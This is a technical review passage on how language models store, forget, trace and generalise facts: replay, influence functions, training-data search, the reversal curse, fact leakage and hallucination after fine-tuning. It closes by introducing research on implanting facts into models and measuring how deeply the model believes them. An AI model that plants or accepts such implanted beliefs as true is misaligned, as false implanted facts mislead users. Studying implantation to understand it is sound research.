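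These results come from two sentences in very small models. Larger models surely recall both capitals reliably, but they might show the same instability for facts that are as hard for them as "Tokyo" was for Pythia-70M. A researcher who examined a single checkpoint could easily conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

A model can forget far more when its training text changes. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of invented people, then fine-tuned it on another. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. Models forgot less in Chang and colleagues' experiments, probably because most of the text stayed the same. Attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' model, and a simple network with one MLP and no attention forgot in much the same way.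 This suggests that the new facts overwrote the associations in the MLPs but left the circuits that retrieve them intact.

In a small test on real facts, Llama 3.1 8B knew 43 Gene Ontology codes before fine-tuning, and about half of them were in the training examples. It was more likely to forget the codes that were missing from the examples. Repeating a fact seems to help the model retain it, though 43 codes are too few for a precise estimate.

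Developers who continue to pretrain a model on new material usually mix in some of the old text, which they call replay. They can instead penalise large changes to the weights. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in a mathematical theory of a single-layer transformer. In this theory, the model stores facts as associations between individual tokens and answers, and the strength of each association depends on how often the token and answer occur together.

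Suppose, with invented numbers, that people called John studied mathematics in 80 percent of the old biographies and 10 percent of the new ones. Training on the new biographies alone moves the association towards 10 percent. According to the theory, a penalty slows this down without changing where it ends. If a fifth of the training text is old, however, the association moves towards

$$0.2 \times 80 + 0.8 \times 10 = 24 \text{ percent}$$

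and some of the old pattern survives however long training lasts. A penalty could still be useful in practice, since developers may stop long before the model reaches that end point.

Replay requires old text, which a developer who starts from someone else's model may not have. Wang and colleagues have the original model write a substitute. Their method, STOC, prompts the model with the passages in the new material that contribute most to its attention. The model's continuations contain facts from its earlier training on related subjects, and the developer mixes these continuations into the new text. The team reports that this reduces forgetting on invented and real data. Any errors in the continuations would also become training text.

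When Zucchet and colleagues replayed old biographies by mixing them into the new ones, the model eventually recovered part of what it had lost, but the initial collapse still happened. Even with replay, a developer who stops training early could therefore end up with a model that has lost many old facts and gained few new ones.

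## Can a stored fact be traced back to the text that taught it?

When researchers insert an invented fact into a model's training text, they know where the model learned it. An ordinary fact may appear in thousands of passages, and other passages may make the answer more likely without stating it. Tracing a fact therefore involves asking both which training texts state it and which ones changed the model's answer. If thousands of pages already say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, another page that says so may change nothing, while a list of Paris hotels might make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a French landmark.

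### Searching the training text

The simplest tool is a search engine for the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and everything the model trained on. For OLMo 2 32B, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

The program first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear verbatim in the training text. To avoid stock phrases, it multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. It keeps at most 23 stretches from an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the team's speed test. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer. The process takes about 4.5 seconds. It is fast because the index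 lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 42 comparisons.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. Liu and colleagues warn that such pages did not necessarily cause the answer and are not evidence that it is true. A verbatim search also misses texts that state the fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. After the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than their own method on passages of more than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match.

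In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched for facts instead of phrases. They used nanochat, a family of small models that Karpathy designed, and its public training text of 97 million web documents. For each question, they took the 100 documents ranked highest by BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. They kept the documents that contained the answer and had a language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. This check removed, for example, a report of a team's loss to South Carolina, which had matched a question about who won a basketball championship.

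Of 3,610 questions people had typed into Google, 66.2 percent had a supporting document. Models with 1.9 billion weights correctly answered about 20 percent of the supported questions, and one of them correctly answered 0.8 percent of the unsupported ones. These small models nearly always needed a supporting document to answer correctly, but having one was usually not enough. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five.

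### Estimating what a text did to the model

To find out whether a passage changed an answer, researchers could train the model again without it. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the trained model alone. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The influence of a training text $z_m$ is

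$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta)$$

θ is the model's weights, and f is the logarithm of the probability of the answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how much f would change if each weight increased slightly. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts $z_m$, and training on $z_m$ pushes the weights in the direction of the loss's negative gradient. H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the loss on the whole training text curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the push on weights where a small change would sharply increase that loss.

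Suppose a model has two weights and the text pushes them by 3 and −1. If the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, the pushes become 3 and −0.25. If f rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, the influence is

$$2 \times 3 + 1 \times (-0.25) = 5.75$$

To estimate the effect of one more copy of the text, we divide by the number of training texts. With 1,000 texts, one more copy raises the logarithm of the answer's probability by about 0.006, which makes the answer roughly 0.6 percent more probable.

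For 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the layers as independent and build each layer's part of H mainly from two much smaller tables, using an approximation called EK-FAC. They include only the MLP weights and hold attention fixed. Even then, computing gradients for the full training text would take as much computation as pretraining, so they either examine 10,000 passages selected by a word search or scan a sample of at least 10 million passages. In the larger scan, they compress the gradients of many questions so that they can process each passage once for all the questions.

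One study found that influence on a model's answers was spread over many training passages. In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. A passage that mentioned the answer before the subject of the question had almost no influence, so a text can state a fact and still have little effect on how the model answers a particular wording of the question.

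### Stating a fact and moving the model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two kinds of tracing directly. Their method, TrackStar, measures whether a training passage and a question with its answer would push the weights in similar directions. For either text z, it computes

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathrm{Loss}(z, \theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

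V holds the typical squared size of each weight's gradient, and dividing the gradient by the square root of V stops a few weights from dominating. P uses random projection to compress the billions of entries to 65,536. R is a rough substitute for the Hessian that also reduces the influence of features shared by all the questions, such as their wording. TrackStar then scales the question's list and the passage's list to length one, multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages often rank highly because their gradients are large.

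These shortcuts let the team search all 365 million passages they had used to train a model with 8 billion weights, although the compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. They tested methods on about 5,400 facts in two ways. The first test measured how well a method found passages that state a fact. The score was one divided by the rank of the first such passage, averaged over the facts. If that passage ranks first for one fact and fourth for another, the score is 0.625. The second test measured influence. The team trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved passages separately, then averaged the changes in the answer's probability.

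| Method | Average of 1/rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko, a text embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

Ordinary text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones TrackStar chose raised the fact's probability by 0.90 points, while those known to state the fact raised it by 0.52.

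One reason is that a model's answer can be a guess based on related information. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the top passage was about a political scientist also called Alemayehu, which may have strengthened a link between the name and Ethiopia. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Other results look like noise, such as a page about a comics podcast returned for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

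A passage that taught the model a common fact early in training may seem to have no influence by the end, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns the fact. With the usual loss, the gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Other things being equal, the gradient at p = 0.99 is a tenth of the gradient at p = 0.9. TrackStar and the one-step test both measure how training on a passage again would change the finished model, which is not quite the same as measuring whether the passage taught it the fact. The test may also favour TrackStar, since both depend on the finished model's gradients.

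Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was better at finding passages that state the fact with larger models and longer training. It could also reveal mistakes in the answer key. It found supporting passages for 28.5 percent of the model's answers that had been marked wrong, and many of these answers were right. For instance, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the key listed him as a comedian.

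### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple maths problems. They ranked 5 million passages by influence for two Cohere models, using 40 questions of each kind per model. For the 7-billion-weight model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages for 55 percent of the factual questions. For the 35-billion-weight model, which got more obscure questions, it appeared for 30 percent. For the maths problems, they found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

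For maths questions, the influential passages often showed how to solve that type of problem. When the models calculated the slope of a line, passages with the method in code or formulas were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 problems in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A passage that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different passages. Relative to the information in the answer, each passage usually influenced maths answers less than factual ones.

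The sample was a small part of the training text, so the researchers could have missed rare passages containing the exact solutions. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained solution steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, in passages that ranked outside the 500 most influential. In the larger model, the highest-ranked passages accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for maths than for facts, perhaps because a model needs many repetitions to memorise a fact.

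### How good are the estimates?

The clean test is to remove the suspected texts, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. This is rarely practical, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, did it with models of 86 and 152 million weights that learned arithmetic alongside web text. Their method traces the influence of each block of text through the training steps. They compared its predictions with the actual effects of removing blocks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

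Over a full training run, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer. Capping them fixed this, but agreement was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model. The ranking of individual blocks hardly carried over to a run with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser (a correlation of at most 0.09), although broad patterns by type of text did. The influence of a single text may therefore depend largely on the particular training run. The models were trained on many examples of arithmetic, so facts that appear in only a few texts could behave differently.

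Removing one document at a time can also mislead. If 50 documents teach the same fact and any 49 of them would be enough, each will seem to have no influence, although together they are the whole cause.

Larger models need a substitute for retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a model trained on the extra text but kept close to its current weights and outputs. This tests the arithmetic, but they acknowledge that in earlier studies influence functions predicted the effects of retraining poorly. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They gave a more basic reason, which is that a change in the weights need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

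Another substitute is to teach a model invented facts, so that the source documents are known. *DataDignity* (2026) does this with fabricated encyclopedia articles. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on made-up functions and sorting rules, and varied how many documents taught each one. As the number of documents per function rose from one to 50, the share of source documents ranked correctly fell from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC and from about 90 to under 10 percent for TRAK, another gradient method. BM25 did well throughout, but the invented names made its task easy.

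The gradient methods failed largely because they averaged over whole documents, while the evidence was in a few tokens. The usual loss also shrank the gradients of tokens the model had already learned. The team removed the factor that caused this shrinkage, 1 − p, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per function, these changes raised the share of source documents that the simplest method found from 1 to 100 percent.

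They also tested the new loss on an existing set of real facts, where it was practical to remove the highest-ranked documents and retrain. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 40 percent when TRAK ranked the documents with the new loss, compared with 8 percent with the old one. But even this experiment tested fine-tuning on a limited collection of texts, not pretraining on trillions of tokens.

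For now, the choice of attribution method largely determines which training texts a user will see. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings and shared words agreed little about which documents mattered.

### Missing text or failed learning?

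When a model gets a fact wrong, a developer often needs to know only whether the training text lacked the fact or the model failed to learn it, rather than which exact text led to the answer. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model trained from scratch, describes how the company told these two causes apart.

The team noticed that a small model with web search beat a larger one without it on short factual questions, so the answers were available online. They retrieved pages that helped with these questions, confirmed that training on such pages raised the scores, and found that only 35 percent of the pages were in the training text. Filters had removed another 24 percent from the raw collection, and the team had never collected the remaining 41 percent. They doubled the raw collection and improved the filters, since a small classifier had been rejecting useful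 pages that a larger one would have kept.

These figures count pages, and a fact on a missing page may still appear elsewhere in the training text. To study learning separately, the team used encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers. A model trained repeatedly on the original pages scored 59.5 percent. Adding rewritten versions and question-answer pairs raised this to 66.4 percent, so some of the errors came from failing to learn facts that were in the text.

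Adding pages was not enough either. In longer training runs on the enlarged collection, factual scores did not improve as expected and sometimes fell below those of shorter runs. Yandex's explanation is that each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text. More passes through the data didn't help, but rewriting about 30 percent of the factual pages raised the score on a harder test by about 3 points in a short run. These results fit the link between frequency and recall in *NanoKnow*, though Yandex didn't test its explanation separately. A model could also answer wrongly because it fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, the third cause that Calderon and colleagues studied.

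Yandex made these decisions using text search and training experiments, without influence scores. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge tracing methods by how much they help with such decisions. It adds that texts that strongly shaped a model earlier are not always the best ones for training it further.

### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't do most of this work if a company keeps its training data secret. They can search the public web, but finding a page there doesn't show that the model trained on it, because the company may have filtered it out. Yandex's filters, for example, removed many useful pages that the company had already collected. Failing to find a page also proves little, because training data can include scanned books and text written by other models, as Yandex's data does.

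If the weights are public but the data are not, researchers can compute gradients for any text. They can then estimate how training on that text now would change the model, but not whether the text was in the original data. If the model is available only through an online service, they cannot compute gradients. A model that reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word has almost certainly trained on some copy of it, but a correct birth date could have come from any of the pages that mention it.

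## How far does a newly learned fact spread?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on an invented fact, "Ilse Varnholt is the mayor of Lisbon". A person who read this sentence could also answer other questions:

- Who is the mayor of Lisbon? (Ilse Varnholt)
- What language do most people speak in the city that Ilse Varnholt runs? (Portuguese)
- Who is the mayor of the city where the Belém Tower stands? (Ilse Varnholt)

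The same person wouldn't conclude that Varnholt also runs Porto, or start naming Lisbon as a good place to ski. Language models, by contrast, often fail to answer questions that follow from a new fact, and learning the fact can change their answers to unrelated questions.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 people the name came first, and for another 30 the description came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be turned around. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. The table shows the percentage of new questions that the largest version, with 175 billion weights, answered correctly:

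| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A model trained on sentences that put the name first didn't give the right name a higher probability than a random one when the order was reversed. Twelve runs across four model sizes showed no significant difference, and a training set of 40,000 examples didn't help. Yet models easily reverse such a sentence when it is in their context, so they can process the relation.

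Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent correctly 79 percent of the time, but when given that parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. The second question used only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly, so the test left out any pairs it could complete only from parent to child. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and the researchers call this result tentative.

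The cause seems to be what the model is trained to predict. From our sentence, the model learns to predict "Lisbon" after "Ilse Varnholt is the mayor of". It also learns to predict the name, but only from the words before it, which don't mention Lisbon.

A simple model of memory from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, makes this more precise. As in the earlier account of MLPs, each subject has a key k, and each answer has an output direction u. One training step on a fact with subject x and answer a changes the score of any answer y to a question about any subject h by

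$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\big[u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\big]\,(k_x\cdot k_h)$$

Here η is the size of the step and $\bar u$ is the average output direction of the answers the model currently predicts. For the reversed question, h is Lisbon and y is Varnholt. The step pushes the output towards "Lisbon", so we shouldn't expect it to make "Varnholt" more likely, even if the two keys are similar. To store the reverse, the model needs another step in which "Varnholt" is the answer.

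Most remedies for the reversal curse also train the model in the reverse direction. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains on every text twice, once normally and once backwards with names kept intact. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on one set of reversed questions for GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps, and 0 percent for Llama.

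But these models may just be learning two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training objectives that let models use the text on both sides of a gap. The models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict the name, and their activations looked as though each direction was stored separately.

A model can also reverse statements that shouldn't be reversed, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls over-reversal. For example, "Ilse Varnholt is a politician" doesn't make "Ilse Varnholt" the right answer to "Who is a politician?"

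### Combining two facts

To name the language of Varnholt's city, a model has to connect Varnholt to Lisbon and Lisbon to Portuguese. If it can write "Lisbon" before answering, it can take these steps one at a time, so researchers usually test whether it can answer without writing anything first.

It often can if the second fact is one it already knew. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught OLMo-7B facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what people in his city speak. They ranked the right answer among a set of options, where 0 means that it came first. They then repeated the training with some of the layers frozen. Here are the average ranks, with our example to show the two types of question:

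| Frozen layers | Varnholt → Lisbon → Portuguese | Belém Tower → Lisbon → Varnholt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new fact perfectly in the first three rows, but what else it could do with the fact depended on where training had stored it. Early and middle layers look up the first fact, and late layers look up the second. If only the late layers contain the link from Varnholt to Lisbon, the model retrieves "Lisbon" too late to look up the language. Feng and colleagues conclude that someone who edits a fact should edit it throughout the network. Location therefore matters in practice, even though an edit can succeed at almost any layer.

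Models do worse when both facts are new. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models on invented people, cities and countries. The models had seen both facts about each test person, but never in combination. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across ten models with 160 million weights, and from 30 to 54 percent across ten with 410 million. Models of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed, so chance in pretraining affected how well they could use facts they learned during fine-tuning.

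Training on examples of combined facts doesn't necessarily solve this. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models learn to combine facts that appeared in such examples but fail to combine facts they saw only in isolation. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a standard transformer answered almost no questions whose middle step, such as Lisbon, had never served as a middle step in training. They then built models that pass the middle step on as a token embedding. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When these versions were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, although they still recalled both facts.

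Larger models do somewhat better. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, tested models on birth years, and all of them scored at least 99 percent when the question took one step. When they had to go through another person first, only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate answer correctly but its higher layers often didn't use it.

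### Learning from context instead

If the sentence about Varnholt is in the prompt, a model can usually answer the reversed question. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its context or as training text. On Berglund and colleagues' reversed questions, the model was nearly perfect with the material in context but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose a wrong name that it had learned to produce in training.

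The difference was smaller in other tests. One used nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another used a hierarchy of 110 categories, described in 2,200 short training articles with all the real words replaced. Here fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could infer the answer from related facts. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it may link eagles to birds through the wings. Context still worked better, except on categories about which the text gave only one fact, where neither method did well.

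The researchers then used the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its context to improve its training text. They had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also had it read the whole collection and write down what followed from combining each document with the others. Fine-tuning on the expanded text often worked even better than learning from context. In our example, the developer would add "The mayor of Lisbon is Ilse Varnholt" and "Ilse Varnholt runs a Portuguese-speaking city". This works for conclusions that a person or model thinks of in advance.

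*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models can learn an unfamiliar structure from a prompt but be largely unable to use it for another task.

### When a new word leaks

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues studied the opposite problem. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords (three each of colours, places, jobs and foods). The texts ranged from plain facts to randomly ordered words. One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and joy as most often associated with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

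The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each text, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other material. They then measured how much the keyword's probability had risen after unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

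If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent after one prompt and from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent after another, the ratios are 100 and 2, and the score is their average, 51. A high score therefore doesn't always mean the model will write the word often, although Sun and colleagues confirmed that the model wrote it more often as the probability rose.

The best predictor of the leak was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the new text before training. The word tended to leak if that probability was below about 0.1 percent and hardly leaked if it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and in one test it appeared after only three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart. All 110 texts for a keyword shared the same test prompts, so differences in how common the keywords were can't explain the pattern. After "Ilse Varnholt is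 the mayor of", for example, a model might well give "Lisbon" a probability above 0.1 percent. If so, the fact should leak little. A text that said she was mayor of the Moon would probably leak more.

To test whether surprise causes the leak, the researchers rewrote the four worst texts for each keyword so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word. This lowered the score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two models. Some of that drop might have happened anyway because the researchers had picked the most extreme cases, but simply rewording the same texts lowered the score less.

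They found their other remedy by accident. Discarding the largest 8 percent of the weight changes reduced the leak in PaLM 2 by a median of 96 percent, while the model still remembered the text. They don't know why this works or why surprising words leak. Memorisation and leakage rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so the idea that surprising words leak because they take more learning fits only PaLM 2. When the text was in the context instead of the training data, the link between surprise and leakage was much weaker.

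### New facts and old answers

A new fact that leaks into answers to other questions can also replace correct answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) collected real facts and asked PaLM 2 about each one 170 times. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

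The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. If the researchers stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate test questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had hardly learned them. Longer training did harm. A linear formula described test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

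K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has fitted, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has fitted. If half of the set is unknown, accuracy is about 40.6 percent when the model has fitted only the known half and 36.4 percent when it has fitted everything. The worst case was a training set of only unknown facts. After 50 passes through it, the model correctly answered only 56 percent of the questions that the original model had always answered correctly.

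*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same effect in long answers and in instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and then tried to find the cause. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on old facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones, but stayed level when the training set contained only facts it already knew.

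One explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) argues that a model can learn to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer even when its weights contain the right one. Alternatively, the new facts might use up the model's capacity or interfere with similar old ones.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points if the invented places had name-like names and by no more than 4 points if they had codes. Lack of capacity should have caused damage in both cases. In a test with 10,000 facts and four degrees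 of similarity to real city names, the loss grew with similarity, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

Similarity could matter because, in the formula for a training step, a change to one subject's scores carries over to another subject in proportion to how much their keys overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" adds 5 points to the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, and that Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.6. "Greece" then gains 3 points for Milan, and if "Italy" was ahead by only 2, the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap were 0.1, "Greece" would gain only half a point and the model would still place Milan in Italy.

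However, the theory predicts the order of the results better than their size. In the theory, damage grows with the number of new facts times the square of their overlap with old ones. With the average similarities the team measured, 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for names, a million codes should do more harm than 10,000 names, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative. A habit of guessing might also be limited to questions that resemble the training examples, so the experiment weakens the guessing explanation without ruling it out.

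In any case, two remedies reduced the forgetting. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on old facts at 93 percent, compared with 78 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. The second remedy was to train the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and then penalise any departure from the copy's output probabilities. This reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the remedy reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

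### Facts that no text states

Despite these failures, some inferences go surprisingly far. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". It used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances. No text identified City 50337 as Paris. When asked directly, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They also gave a 57 percent probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

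In another task, models trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions, each labelled only with a random string of letters, could often write down the function and even invert it. The researchers suggest an explanation for this apparent exception to the reversal curse: the model already knew how to invert simple functions, so it only had to work out which function it had been given. Something similar may apply to Paris. A model that links City 50337 to what it knows about Paris can predict thousands of distances at once, so training rewards the inference, whereas nothing in the training on Varnholt rewards predicting her name from Lisbon.

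Models did worse here when given examples in context than when fine-tuned on them, the reverse of Lampinen and colleagues' result. But the prompts held at most 200 examples, while training used thousands, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing. The inferences were also unreliable. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

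Training on a narrow subject can change a model's general behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites 2025 work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as though it lived in the 19th century.

### What decides how far a fact spreads?

Feng and colleagues think that models learn during pretraining how to use new facts, whenever they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. A model that has learned which city someone lives in can learn to infer that person's language from the city. If it is trained on the language before the city, it can only memorise the language.

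This theory predicts that the order of the training text matters. To test this, the researchers paired cities with random animals and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the "dax" facts before the "wug" conclusions, or mixed with them, could later draw the same kind of conclusion about new people. Models that learned the conclusions first were much worse at this, although they had learned the same sentences. The theory also predicts that the weight changes from learning the conclusions should help a model that has learned different facts. When the researchers added these changes to such a model, the average rank of the conclusions that fitted its facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Both predictions held in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, but even the models trained in the wrong order generalised a little, which the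 theory doesn't explain.

How far a new fact spreads is also related to how the model represents what it already knows. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each answer in a known relation an arbitrary new label. If the relation was which continent a city is in, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then taught a model that Paris goes with "crab", along with other examples, and asked for Munich's label without revealing the rule. Models did this well for some relations and badly for others. The best predictor was how easily a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations before this training. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the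 subjects were and the size of the relation. A model can therefore know a fact well and still be unable to build on it. But Mehri and Schütze didn't test whether making a relation easier to read improves learning, so the cause could be something else that correlates with readability.

The same process may explain both their result and Kaplan and colleagues'. Training on Paris changes the answer for Munich, and training on Bergadena changes the answer for Milan, because the model represents the two places in each pair similarly. The change helps when similar subjects share an answer, as European cities do in the "crab" task, but does harm when they don't, as with invented towns assigned to countries at random.

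If so, methods that stop new facts from leaking might also stop useful inferences. Sun and colleagues checked that the model still remembered the original text. They also checked that it predicted Wikipedia text as well as before when they discarded the largest weight changes. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well the model learned the new facts, kept its old ones and followed instructions. Neither team tested whether a model treated this way could still name the language of Varnholt's city. The models in these 2026 experiments had at most 27 billion weights, and the largest commercial models may combine facts more reliably.

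## Does a model believe the facts it has been trained on?

A model trained on the sentence about Ilse Varnholt may name the language of her city but retract the claim as soon as a user objects. It would then hold the new fact less firmly than the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. The paper tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for ordinary truths.

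### Three ways to implant a fact

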